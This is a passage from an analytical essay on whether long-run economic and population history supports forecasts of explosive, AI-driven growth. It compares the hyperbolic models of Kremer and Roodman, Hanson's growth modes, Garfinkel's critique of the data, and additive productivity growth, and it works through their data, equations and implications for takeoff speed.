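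The population figure for 10,000 BCE is more uncertain but matters less here, because the error is spread over ten thousand years. The Census Bureau's range is 1 to 10 million. With 170 million people in the year 1, growth in the first period was between 0.028% and 0.051% a year, below the second period's 0.061% at either end of the range.

### Garfinkel's audit

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most detailed check of these data by someone interested in AI forecasting. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate had risen with the size of the economy since farming began, or had mainly jumped around the Industrial Revolution. He looked at Kremer's population figures, Chinese population history, and estimates based on genetics and archaeology.

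As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Even at face value, the premodern figures show little acceleration. Garfinkel fitted the equation

growth rate = a × (population)^b

in which b is 0 if growth is exponential and 1 if the growth rate is proportional to population. He started in 10,000 BCE and added later data points one by one. Until about 1750, he could not statistically distinguish b from zero. When he gave longer intervals more weight, b was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Birchenall also found no hyperbolic growth in Kremer's data up to 1500.

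Garfinkel gives these results little weight because the data are so poor. The results are also consistent with some acceleration, since his confidence interval for b in the period up to 1700 was about −0.2 to 0.5.

China has better records than most places, but its history is hard to read as steady acceleration. By McEvedy and Jones's estimates, its population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. Garfinkel thinks regional populations generally went through surges like this one, as well as contractions. Another Chinese surge, in the eighteenth century, owed much to potatoes and maize from the Americas, which grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. He cites estimates that Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Fast population growth is therefore weak evidence of fast innovation.

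The genetic estimates were even less useful. Geneticists estimate "effective population size", which depends on genetic diversity. If one group wipes out another and takes its land, the number of people can rise while diversity falls. When a reader raised this objection, Garfinkel agreed that the genetic data probably provide no useful evidence about growth in total population.

Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Christiano accepted much of his criticism of the data but did not think it supported this conclusion. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the estimated population for the year 1 could account for the apparent speed-up before 1500, and that the real error could easily be larger. But he thought that throwing out bad data mostly returns people to their earlier beliefs, rather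 than favouring a sudden change.

Christiano pointed out that discarding those centuries also removes some evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth between the years 1 and 1500 was slower than that theory predicts. Growth still clearly sped up over much longer periods, and again after 1500, where the data are better. Garfinkel doubts that the later data help to separate the two theories, since growth would also rise during a transition lasting a few centuries. The disagreement then depends on which theory was more plausible to begin with.

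Rough figures can still rule some things out. Christiano supposed that population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before year 0, far more than in any estimate. But if population only doubled between 0 and 1500, it would have grown about 100-fold in those ten thousand years at the same rate. That is much closer to the 42-fold rise in Kremer's figures, so the case for early acceleration again depends on the population in the year 1.

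### Radiocarbon dates as a count of people

Archaeology offers evidence that does not come from McEvedy and Jones. Plants and animals take in radioactive carbon while they live, and it decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date charcoal, seeds and bones. In 1987 John Rick proposed using the number of such dates as a measure of population, according to *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP (3550–1550 BCE)*. A larger population should leave more sites, which should yield more dates.

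Each measurement gives a range of possible calendar years, some more likely than others. Researchers add up these probabilities for all the samples from a region, and the height of the resulting curve at each date is a rough index of how many people lived there. The index can show that a population doubled, but not whether it went from one million to two or from five to ten.

The loss of old material can distort the curve badly. *Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe* tests its data against a standard formula in which the amount of material surviving from t years ago is proportional to (t + 2,176)^−1.39. By this formula, if a population stayed the same size, archaeologists would find 4.4 times as much material from 2,000 years ago as from 10,000 years ago. The apparent growth rate would also rise, from 0.011% a year at the earlier date to 0.033% at the later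 one, so decay alone can look like accelerating growth. Researchers can correct for the loss, but the shape of the corrected curve depends partly on the formula.

Archaeologists' dating practices also distort the record. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* points out that a wealthy project may date many samples from one site, while a rescue dig dates one or two from a site of similar size. Researchers often group dates from the same site to correct for this, but then a city may count for no more than a village. Archaeologists also use radiocarbon less systematically for periods with other evidence, such as coins and written records. For the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* notes that the trend becomes harder to interpret after about 2,700 years ago. The method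 is therefore least helpful for the centuries around the year 1, where the written estimates most need checking.

Most of the radiocarbon curves Garfinkel looked at show a large burst of population growth, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or declining population. Growth during the few thousand years around each burst was about as fast as the standard estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If those rates are right, populations may have grown as fast in earlier periods as they did in those later centuries. But Garfinkel read the rates off published graphs without analysing the data himself, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that they are useless for deciding between the two theories.

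Later work complicates the picture. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) used a global database of radiocarbon dates to study eight regions. It found that populations expanded in waves, with eight waves in the Middle East between about 12,000 and 8,000 years ago and ten in Europe over the past 8,000 years. During these expansions, growth rates rose as populations grew, as they also did during the Industrial Revolution.

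This supports the idea that larger populations can speed up their own growth. It is weaker evidence for one acceleration lasting ten thousand years, because each wave also slowed down. The method may also exaggerate the effect. Lima and colleagues selected periods of expansion and smoothed the data with a 200-year rolling average, which makes a sudden rise in growth look gradual. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

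*Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* also finds growth cycles lasting several centuries on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. In Europe, settlement counts support the radiocarbon results. Kremer's world population series has only one decline, after the Black Death. Local booms and busts partly cancel out in a world total, but cycles that coincide across continents would not. The actual world population therefore probably rose much less smoothly than the standard series.

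Historians have improved some regional estimates too. According to Guinnane, early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact ranged from 1.2 to 18 million, and later work narrowed the range to 1.2 to 6.1 million. Maddison replaced 40% of the McEvedy and Jones figures he used for 1500. This work has not yet produced a reliable world total for the ancient period.

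### Growth before and after industrialisation

The conclusion that growth has been much faster in the past two centuries does not depend on these disputed figures. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, uses an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that needs no ancient data. People cannot survive below a certain level of consumption, and income per person in the United States is about 100 times that level. At 2% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 233 years. If American incomes had always grown that fast, people in the late eighteenth century would have been on the edge of starvation, and everyone before them would have been too poor to survive. Earlier growth must therefore have been far slower.

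The population figures also pass the test that the ancient figures fail. In Kremer's series, world population grew by 0.21% a year between 1500 and 1750, from 425 to 720 million, and then by 0.85% a year until it reached 6 billion in the late 1990s. If the true figure for 1750 was higher by a factor of 1.5, the rates become 0.37% and 0.69%. If it was lower by the same factor, they become 0.05% and 1.02%. Population growth speeds up in all three cases, and output grew faster still because incomes were rising.

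The ratio between the new and old growth rates is much less certain. Going from 0.3% to 3% is a tenfold increase, but if the true earlier rate was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold. Benjamin Jones therefore distrusts the argument that one tenfold rise makes another, to 30%, plausible. He argues that the record shows growth can rise by about three percentage points, but shows nothing like a rise of thirty. Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive to the estimate of the earlier rate and that this weakens the argument. He would still use the argument, but only with growth rates that lasted for several doublings of GWP. He also noted that the same objection would have led an economist in 1600 to dismiss growth of 3%.

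It is also unclear from the record whether growth was already accelerating between the spread of farming and about 1500. Fitting a curve to the whole series cannot settle this, because the modern rise is large enough to make the whole record look like one long acceleration, whatever happened earlier. Garfinkel points out that if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, his equation would still give a value of b well above zero.

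## Fitting one accelerating curve to history

The simplest way to use the long record is to fit one accelerating curve to all of it and extend the curve into the future. Researchers have done this since 1960, first with world population and later with gross world product (GWP). The most careful attempt is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). All these curves are versions of the hyperbola, and most of their implications for takeoff follow from a few lines of algebra.

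### The equation

Let Y be output (or population), and suppose that its growth rate g depends on its level:

g = sY^B

This is the hyperbolic equation from the opening section, with s and B in place of k and ε. B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level of output. In the opening section's example, B was 1, so the growth rate doubled whenever output doubled. If B is 0.55, output has to rise about 3.5-fold before the growth rate doubles.

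Since g is (dY/dt)/Y, the equation is the same as dY/dt = sY^(1+B). The easiest way to solve it is to follow Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows:

d(Y^(−B))/dt = −B · Y^(−B−1) · dY/dt = −sB

The right-hand side is constant, so Y^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date T. Output becomes infinite at T, which is the finite-time singularity. At any earlier date t, Y^(−B) equals sB(T − t), so

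Y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

Putting this back into the growth equation gives

g = 1/(B(T − t))

Both s and Y have dropped out, so growth depends only on B and the number of years left. If B is 1, growth is 2% a year with 50 years left, 4% with 25 years left and 20% with 5 years left. Given B, we can also calculate T from the current growth rate, so any prediction of T implies a particular growth rate today.

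### People, ideas and more people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) expresses the feedback loop between people and ideas mathematically. Its simplest model combines two assumptions.

The first is that food limits population. When technology improves, people have more surviving children, and population grows until income per person is back where it started. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. If land accounts for a third of output, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

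The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions. Technology grows at a rate qP, where P is population and q is a constant, so population grows at a rate 3qP and follows a hyperbola with B equal to 1.

In Kremer's regression on a million years of estimates, population grows by about 0.52% a year for each billion people alive. When he estimated B from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1970. The early figures are the shaky ones discussed in the previous section.

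Kremer also has evidence that doesn't depend on growth rates in the distant past. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster, and they did. By 1500, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, bone needles and the means to make fire, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the five regions would have had a 1 in 120 chance of ranking in this order by technology.

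Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and crops as well as size. The simple model also fits population densities poorly. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if the response to population is about six times as strong as in Kremer's regression, and even then it predicts just 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas. The comparison is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its magnitude.

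Ideas may also get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B falls from 1 to about two-thirds in Kremer's model. Growth still accelerates because the number of inventors rises fast enough to compensate.

This acceleration eventually causes its own end, because population can grow only so fast. In the example with land, population must grow three times as fast as technology to hold income per person steady. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, which could offset technological progress of only 0.7% a year. Once technology improves faster than that, people get richer. Kremer assumes that population growth rises with income among the poor but falls with income among the better off, as studies of fertility suggest. Once enough people are well off, rising incomes slow population growth, which breaks the feedback loop.

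The growth model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a rapid rise. In models like these, the hyperbola describes only the period before the feedback loop breaks.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), the electrical engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population. They used 24 estimates for dates between the years 0 and 1958 and found a best-fitting B of about 1, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. On their curve, population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster didn't really believe this and used the equation to get attention.

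The date passed last month, with the world's population at a little over 8 billion. The formula for g shows when growth diverged from the curve. With B equal to 1, it predicts the following average growth rates over a decade. The actual rates are from Kremer's table up to 1990 and Roodman's after that.

| Decade | Population growth on the 1960 curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.4% | 1.8% |
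| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990s | 3.2% | 1.4% |

Population growth fell below the curve in the 1970s, but population itself stayed above it for years afterward because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* puts the visible departure from the curve at around 2000. Anyone who compared only the level of population with the curve would have missed the change in growth for about twenty years.

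### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman applied the same idea to GWP, which he considers a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019, when GWP reached $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. For most dates before 1500, he had population estimates but no income estimates, so he filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose along with population. He gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones.

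For the period after 1950, he preferred to use one figure per decade, although annual figures exist, because annual output dips in recessions and then recovers. In a model that relates the level of output to its later growth, these recoveries could be misread as evidence against acceleration. This choice leaves 36 figures, or 35 intervals.

Kremer had fitted the smooth equation and treated each period's deviation from it as a separate error. But shocks have lasting effects when growth depends on size. A plague lowers output, and lower output then means slower growth for centuries. Roodman therefore built the shocks into the equation:

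dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the accelerating growth from the smooth equation. If δ is negative, the δY term is steady depreciation, as when skills are lost or machines wear out. In the last term, dW is a random step up or down at each instant, and σ sets the typical step size.

Roodman includes the square root for convenience. When he replaces Y with Y^(−B), as in the solution above, the equation becomes one that financial economists use to model interest rates. That equation has an exact solution, so he can calculate how probable each GWP figure is given the one before it, whether the two are nine or five thousand years apart. He then chooses the constants that make the whole series most probable.

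To check the method, he simulated histories with a known B and tried to recover it. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

For the actual series, "Modeling the Human Trajectory" estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and depreciation at close to zero. Starting from 2019 output, nearly every simulated future explodes, with a median explosion date of 2047. The 95% range for that median is plus or minus 16 years. This range accounts for uncertainty about the constants but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

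Shocks matter much more over the whole of history. In the twenty simulated histories that Roodman plots for Open Philanthropy, all starting from the level of output in 10,000 BCE, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE.

He repeated the exercise with other data:

| Data | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
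| The same, with early figures divided by up to 2.7 | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early figures multiplied by up to 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |

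Large errors in the ancient figures move the singularity date, T, by only three or four years. The year 10,000 BCE is about 12,000 years before the singularity whether T is 2040 or 2080, so a figure for that year contains almost no information about T. However, Roodman's check shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't test the effect of an error in the year 1 figure alone. The previous section showed that such an error can create or remove an apparent acceleration.

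The treatment of recent data matters much more. Using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade delays the projected explosion by 26 years, although both datasets cover the same economy and period. Roodman has a reason for his choice, but the size of this shift shows that the ±16 years leaves out much of the uncertainty.

Roodman also fitted the model to output per person, but it performs badly there. It gives a B of 1.7, and more than half of the histories it simulates from 10,000 BCE explode within about 3,500 years. Income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly, and an equation with only one variable can't easily produce both. In Kremer's model, population growth holds income down for so long, but Roodman's equation has no separate variable for population.

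### Where the fit fails

Roodman tested whether each GWP figure was likely given the earlier figures. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 paths forward from the previous figure, and ranked the actual figure among the simulated ones. If the model is right, these ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a high rank should not make another high rank more likely.

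Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. The 1870 and 1913 figures were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to some of the industrial revolution's faster growth. The figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 all ranked low. When Roodman fitted the model to the whole series and ranked the figures again, a formal test rejected the assumption that the ranks were independent.

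Random shocks should not produce a century of unusually fast growth followed by decades of unusually slow growth. This pattern suggests that the relation between output and growth changed, perhaps more than once. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past. The next section compares his curve with accounts of history that allow for such breaks.

The fitted shocks are also too large for modern times. The square-root term makes them grow with the economy, and at the 2019 level of output, Roodman's constants imply that annual growth has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. In his data, growth since 1950 has never fallen below −1% or risen much above 7%. Slow growth since 1990 is only mildly unlikely with shocks that large, but it would be much stronger evidence against the model if the shocks were realistic.

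### The starting-level problem

The formula for g exposes a more basic flaw. If B is 0.55 and the singularity is in 2047, then growth in 2019, with 28 years left, should have been

1/(0.55 × 28) = 6.5%

Actual growth that year was about 3%, so the forecast starts from an economy growing twice as fast as the real one.

The gap had been building for decades. On a smooth curve with these constants, average growth rises from 2.2% a year in the 1960s to 5.6% in the 2010s, but in Roodman's data it fell from 4.9% to 3.5%. World output first grew faster than the curve and rose above it, then slowed, much as population did after 1960.

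This happens because the model calculates growth from the level of output alone. GWP was higher in 2019 than at any earlier date, and for most of history higher output went with faster growth, so the model gives a high growth rate. The actual growth rate of recent decades affects the estimated constants, but the forecast doesn't start from that rate.

A forecaster can instead keep B at 0.55, start from a realistic growth rate and calculate the years remaining as 1/(Bg):

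| Growth rate in 2019 | Years to the singularity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% (implied by Roodman's date) | 28 | 2047 |
| 3.5% (average for the 2010s) | 52 | 2071 |
| 3% (close to the actual rate) | 61 | 2080 |
| 2% (output per person in the leading economies) | 91 | 2110 |

The last row is for forecasters who think that world growth is temporarily high because poorer countries are catching up. Small differences in the starting rate have large effects because a hyperbola rises most slowly at the start. Growth takes 33 years to rise from 3% to 6.5%, which is longer than it takes to go from 6.5% to infinity.

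The population forecast doesn't have this problem. With B at 0.56 and a singularity in 2175, it implies population growth of about 1.15% in 2019, close to the actual figure of about 1.1%. The two series give almost the same B, but their singularity dates are more than a century apart, mainly because population growth has slowed so much.

Restarting the curve from 3% growth makes the forecast consistent with current growth but not with history. At any level of output, the restarted curve gives less than half the growth rate of Roodman's fit, which is much too slow for earlier centuries. Using this curve means assuming that something cut the response of growth to output by more than half, and that the old acceleration then resumed from a lower base. Nothing in the data since 1960 shows that it has resumed.

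If growth stays constant, the predicted date of the singularity keeps getting later. At 3.5% a year, the calculation always puts it 52 years away. A forecast based on average growth in the 2010s would have given 2071. World growth was 3.5% again in 2025, so the same calculation now gives 2077.

### What the curve implies about speed

The date is therefore very uncertain, but B alone determines the speed of takeoff on a hyperbola. Under Christiano's test, from the section on measures, takeoff is gradual if output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Any smooth hyperbola with B of 2 or less passes this test.

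The proof takes three steps:

1. Output is proportional to (T − t)^(−1/B), so it doubles whenever the time remaining shrinks by a factor of 2^B.
2. The time remaining at the start of each doubling is therefore 2^B times shorter than at the start of the previous one, and the doublings themselves get shorter by the same factor.
3. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling therefore takes 2^B years. If B is 2 or less, this is at most four years, so output at least doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling begins.

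The same reasoning covers Christiano's expectation of an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, because only the ratio matters.

| B | Length of the doubling before the one-year doubling | Growth in output over the four years before it | Time for growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.5 years | 4.4 times | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 3 times | 15 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 2 times | 7.5 years |
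| 3 | 8 years | 1.7 times | 5 years |

With Roodman's B of 0.55, the result is far from the test's threshold. Growth is already about 25% a year four years before the one-year doubling begins, and about 58% when it begins. Davidson's measure, the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year, is 27 years. Starting the curve from 3% growth instead of 6.5% changes none of these results.

Roodman's estimates for GWP and population are all between 0.43 and 0.63, and Kremer's highest estimate for population is 1.43. Only the estimate for output per person, 1.7, comes close to the boundary of 2. Its standard error is 0.34, so the true value could be above 2, but the model fits that series badly.

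If the acceleration in the long record resumes smoothly, takeoff will be gradual in terms of output, because the curve that fits the record has a long period of visibly faster growth before the explosion. People who expect a sharp takeoff sometimes cite this record as evidence that growth can explode, but a sharp takeoff requires a break from the curve, in which growth skips most of the range between today's 3% and a doubling every year. The automated sector in the earlier example, which quadrupled every year, is such a break because its growth rate does not depend on the size of the economy.

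## Comparing rival descriptions of the same history

Some researchers summarise the growth record as a single accelerating curve. Others see long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, a stack of S-curves or, for recent productivity, a straight line. All of these look plausible on a graph of the past, but they lead to very different forecasts.

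### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides history into growth modes, within which the world economy doubles at regular intervals. It uses 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Most are DeLong's, but for the earliest dates Hanson substitutes newer population estimates, including one based on genetic evidence of about ten thousand people two million years ago.

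Hanson's simplest model adds exponentials together. In a two-sector example, hunting and farming each grow at their own constant rate. Farming starts tiny but grows faster, so it eventually makes up nearly all output, and the whole economy then grows at farming's rate. Hanson needed four such sectors to fit the data, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He had no good interpretation of the 58-year sector, which seems to be there only because a plain sum makes the shift from farming to industry too abrupt.

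He therefore tried a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination:

Y = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a)

Here X is the old mode, Z is the new one, and the power a controls how they combine. If a is 1, Y is the sum of the two. If a is very large, Y is the larger of the two, so growth switches abruptly from one rate to the other. If a is close to zero, the switch is very slow.

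The growth rate of Y is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is Z^a/(X^a + Z^a). This weight follows an S-curve over time and takes 4.4/(a × d) years to rise from 10% to 90%, where d is the difference between the two growth rates. Halving a therefore doubles the length of the transition. The last column below shows the transition length this formula gives for Hanson's fit.

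| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | Power a | Time for weight to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 | 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 0.094 | 430 years |

The farming transition lasted less than three of farming's doubling times, while the industrial transition lasts 68 of industry's doubling times, which makes it much smoother relative to its speed. Hanson's explanation is that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

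On this fit the industrial transition is only half finished, and growth should keep rising towards 11.6% a year.

### Extrapolating to the next mode

Farming's doubling time was about 250 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's was about 140 times shorter than farming's. Hanson also compares the hunting economy to the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years before humans appeared, about 150 times more slowly. If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson writes more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

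Such a mode would bring a sharp takeoff in output even if it arrived smoothly. Suppose that the world economy is growing by 3.5% a year when a mode with a 2.3-week doubling time appears, and that a is 0.094, as in the industrial transition. The new mode's weight then takes about three years to rise from 10% to 90%. Output grows only 1.4-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, well short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires for a gradual takeoff. Annual growth rises from 5% to 20% in about a year and a half.

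The estimate of about two weeks depends on the CES formula. When Hanson applies the same reasoning to the plain sum of four exponentials, the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. If it were four years, output would never double within a single year. The two models have the same number of parameters and fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%.

The estimated end date of the industrial mode is no more certain. If that mode had multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, according to the CES fit. When Hanson instead counts only the doublings that happen while a mode is dominant, he gets 2067 or 2075.

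Roodman points out that a series of such modes also leads to a singularity. A mode that doubles output every two weeks for nine doublings lasts 18 weeks. If each later mode is 150 times faster than the one before it, the next lasts about 20 hours and the one after that about 8 minutes. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the process.

Roodman also objects that the model doesn't explain how a new mode begins. Taken literally, it implies that every mode has been growing since the start of the record. In the plain sum, the industrial sector of 10,000 BCE was smaller than that of 1903 by a factor of 10^239, which makes it far less than one grain of wheat. Hanson sensibly suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, but his equations don't include this condition.

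### One step, or many S-curves

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel defends an alternative that assumes less structure. In this account, growth rose once, over a few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and followed no simple upward trend before that. Of the alternatives to hyperbolic growth, he thinks the most likely is that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

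His main reason is that the economies before and after this change worked so differently. In the earlier ones, most people farmed, plants supplied nearly all the energy, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and organised research hardly existed. Garfinkel cites one account of the change, by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which growing trade raised English wages. This made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. The resulting industries then paid for more research.

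Christiano replied that a long list of causes is an argument for smooth change. If seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, their combined effect is gradual. A sudden step would require a reason for them to change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason, and that Allen's account links several of them. Christiano found a step much easier to believe for the origin of farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, so growth can jump once the amount they grow becomes large.

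Some historians describe each era as an S-curve instead, with a burst of growth that fades until the next breakthrough. Commenters on Garfinkel's post disagreed about whether single industries follow this pattern. One thought most industries start fast and then level off. Christiano thought this was the exception, and gave semiconductors, batteries and farm productivity as examples of steady improvement over decades.

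Even if every technology follows an S-curve, the shape of total output depends on how big the curves are and how often they arrive:

- Equal-sized S-curves that arrive every 20 years add up to a straight line.
- If each is twice as big as the last, they add up to an exponential.
- If each is twice as big and also arrives after half the previous wait, they add up to a hyperbola.

Evidence that individual technologies level off is therefore compatible with gradual takeoff, sharp takeoff and no takeoff.

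### Productivity that grows in a straight line

Growth models usually assume that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a roughly constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows by a roughly constant amount. The economists Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, write the two rules like this, leaving out random noise:

- Exponential: TFP next year = TFP this year × (1 + g)
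- Additive: TFP this year + b

If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first. Forty years later TFP had doubled, so the same increment was 1.25%, and after sixty years it was 1%. An additive rule, in which TFP rises by the same amount each year, would produce the decline in percentage growth that has long puzzled economists. By 2019 this rule puts TFP at 2.8, whereas constant growth of 2.5% would have taken it to 5.9.

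The increment is constant only within a period. Philippon finds that it changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930, so additive growth also describes history as a series of step changes. Between these changes, percentage growth falls towards zero.

A takeoff driven by TFP would need a far bigger increase in the annual increment to TFP than the last one. The American increment rose about 3.5-fold between the 1920s and 1950. Another increase of that size today would raise TFP growth from about 0.8% to 2.9% a year, and reaching 20% a year would take a 24-fold increase. Output could still accelerate without such an increase if machines replaced workers, because TFP excludes growth from adding machines.

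Constant increments also don't rule out a feedback loop, since growth still accelerates in the version of Kremer's model where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology. But research effort rose greatly after 1930 while the increment hardly changed, which weakens the case for expecting acceleration.

### What a fair comparison requires

Any curve fits any data if the errors can be anything. Roodman makes this point with an absurd example: someone could propose the outline of the Manhattan skyline as the true path of world population and attribute every discrepancy to error. To compare two descriptions, a forecaster has to state how errors would be distributed under each, and then calculate how probable the actual data are under each.

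Hanson reports an average error of 10% for the best hyperbola, compared with 1.7% for his CES model. This gap isn't decisive, because his hyperbola is a smooth curve without shocks. A single plague with lasting effects makes it wrong at every later date, while Roodman's version would count the plague only once.

Hanson's CES model has eight adjustable parameters (three growth rates, three starting levels and two powers), while a smooth hyperbola has three. Extra parameters always allow a closer fit, so the fit has to improve enough to justify them. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts ½ ln(n) from the log-probability of the data for each parameter, where n is the number of data points. With 54 points, that is about 2 per parameter. Each new mode adds three parameters, so it has to make the data about 400 times more probable to be worth including.

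*Correlated errors.* If an S-curve levels off in 1950 but population keeps rising, every later error has the same sign. Ten independent errors would all fall on one side of the curve only once in 512 tries, so such a run suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Treating correlated errors as independent also makes evidence look stronger than it is. Hanson's CES fit has 8.5% less squared error than his plain sum. If all 54 errors were independent, the data would be 11 times more probable under the CES model. But Hanson notes that the main errors are swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points tend to be wrong together. If the 54 points carry only as much information as 14 independent ones, the data would be less than twice as probable under the CES model, which is very little evidence for choosing between a next doubling time of two weeks and one of four years.

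*New data.* Hanson refitted both models to data up to 1900 and used them to predict the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that output would rise 35-fold, and it rose 37-fold. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it dated the industrial transition to about 2060. Both models were fitted to data ending in 2000, so the years since then are a further test:

| | Growth in 2025 | Rise in output, 2000 to 2025 |
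|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of four exponentials | 4.7% | 3.1 times |
| CES combination of three | 5.8% | 3.8 times |
| Actual | 3.5% | 2.3 times |
| Actual, with DeLong's allowance for new goods | 4.2% | 2.7 times |

The last row is the fairer comparison because Hanson's series includes that allowance. However, the row assumes the allowance still adds 0.7 percentage points a year. Both models predicted too much growth, and the CES model, which Hanson prefers, did worse in both tests. His smooth hyperbola did worst, since it reached infinity in 2004.

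### Testing additive against exponential growth

Jones and colleagues apply most of these criteria. A straight line and an exponential are hard to tell apart over short periods. If TFP starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year, with measurement noise of about 1%, then after ten years the exponential has reached 1.221 and the line 1.2, a gap of only about twice the noise. The test therefore uses forecasts ten years ahead.

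The comparison covers the United States from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946, and lets the trend in each model drift over time. For each year, both models estimate the current trend from past data only and produce a probability distribution for TFP ten years later. Each model's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The sum of the differences between the two scores is one model's total lead over the other.

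Jones and colleagues start with a 90% probability that the exponential model is better. With the standard formula, a lead of 3 for the additive model would raise its probability from 10% to 69%. They think noise could easily produce a lead of 3, so they divide the lead by four before using it, which raises the probability to only 19%. This caution is reasonable, because ten-year forecasts made in successive years overlap and tend to be wrong together.

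The additive model stays near 10% until about the 1970s and then climbs to nearly 100%, apart from a dip in the 2000s. Its typical ten-year error is 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model. Neither model predicted the faster progress that began in the 1930s. The test can't distinguish between the models using only the data for 1909 to 1949 that Solow had in 1957.

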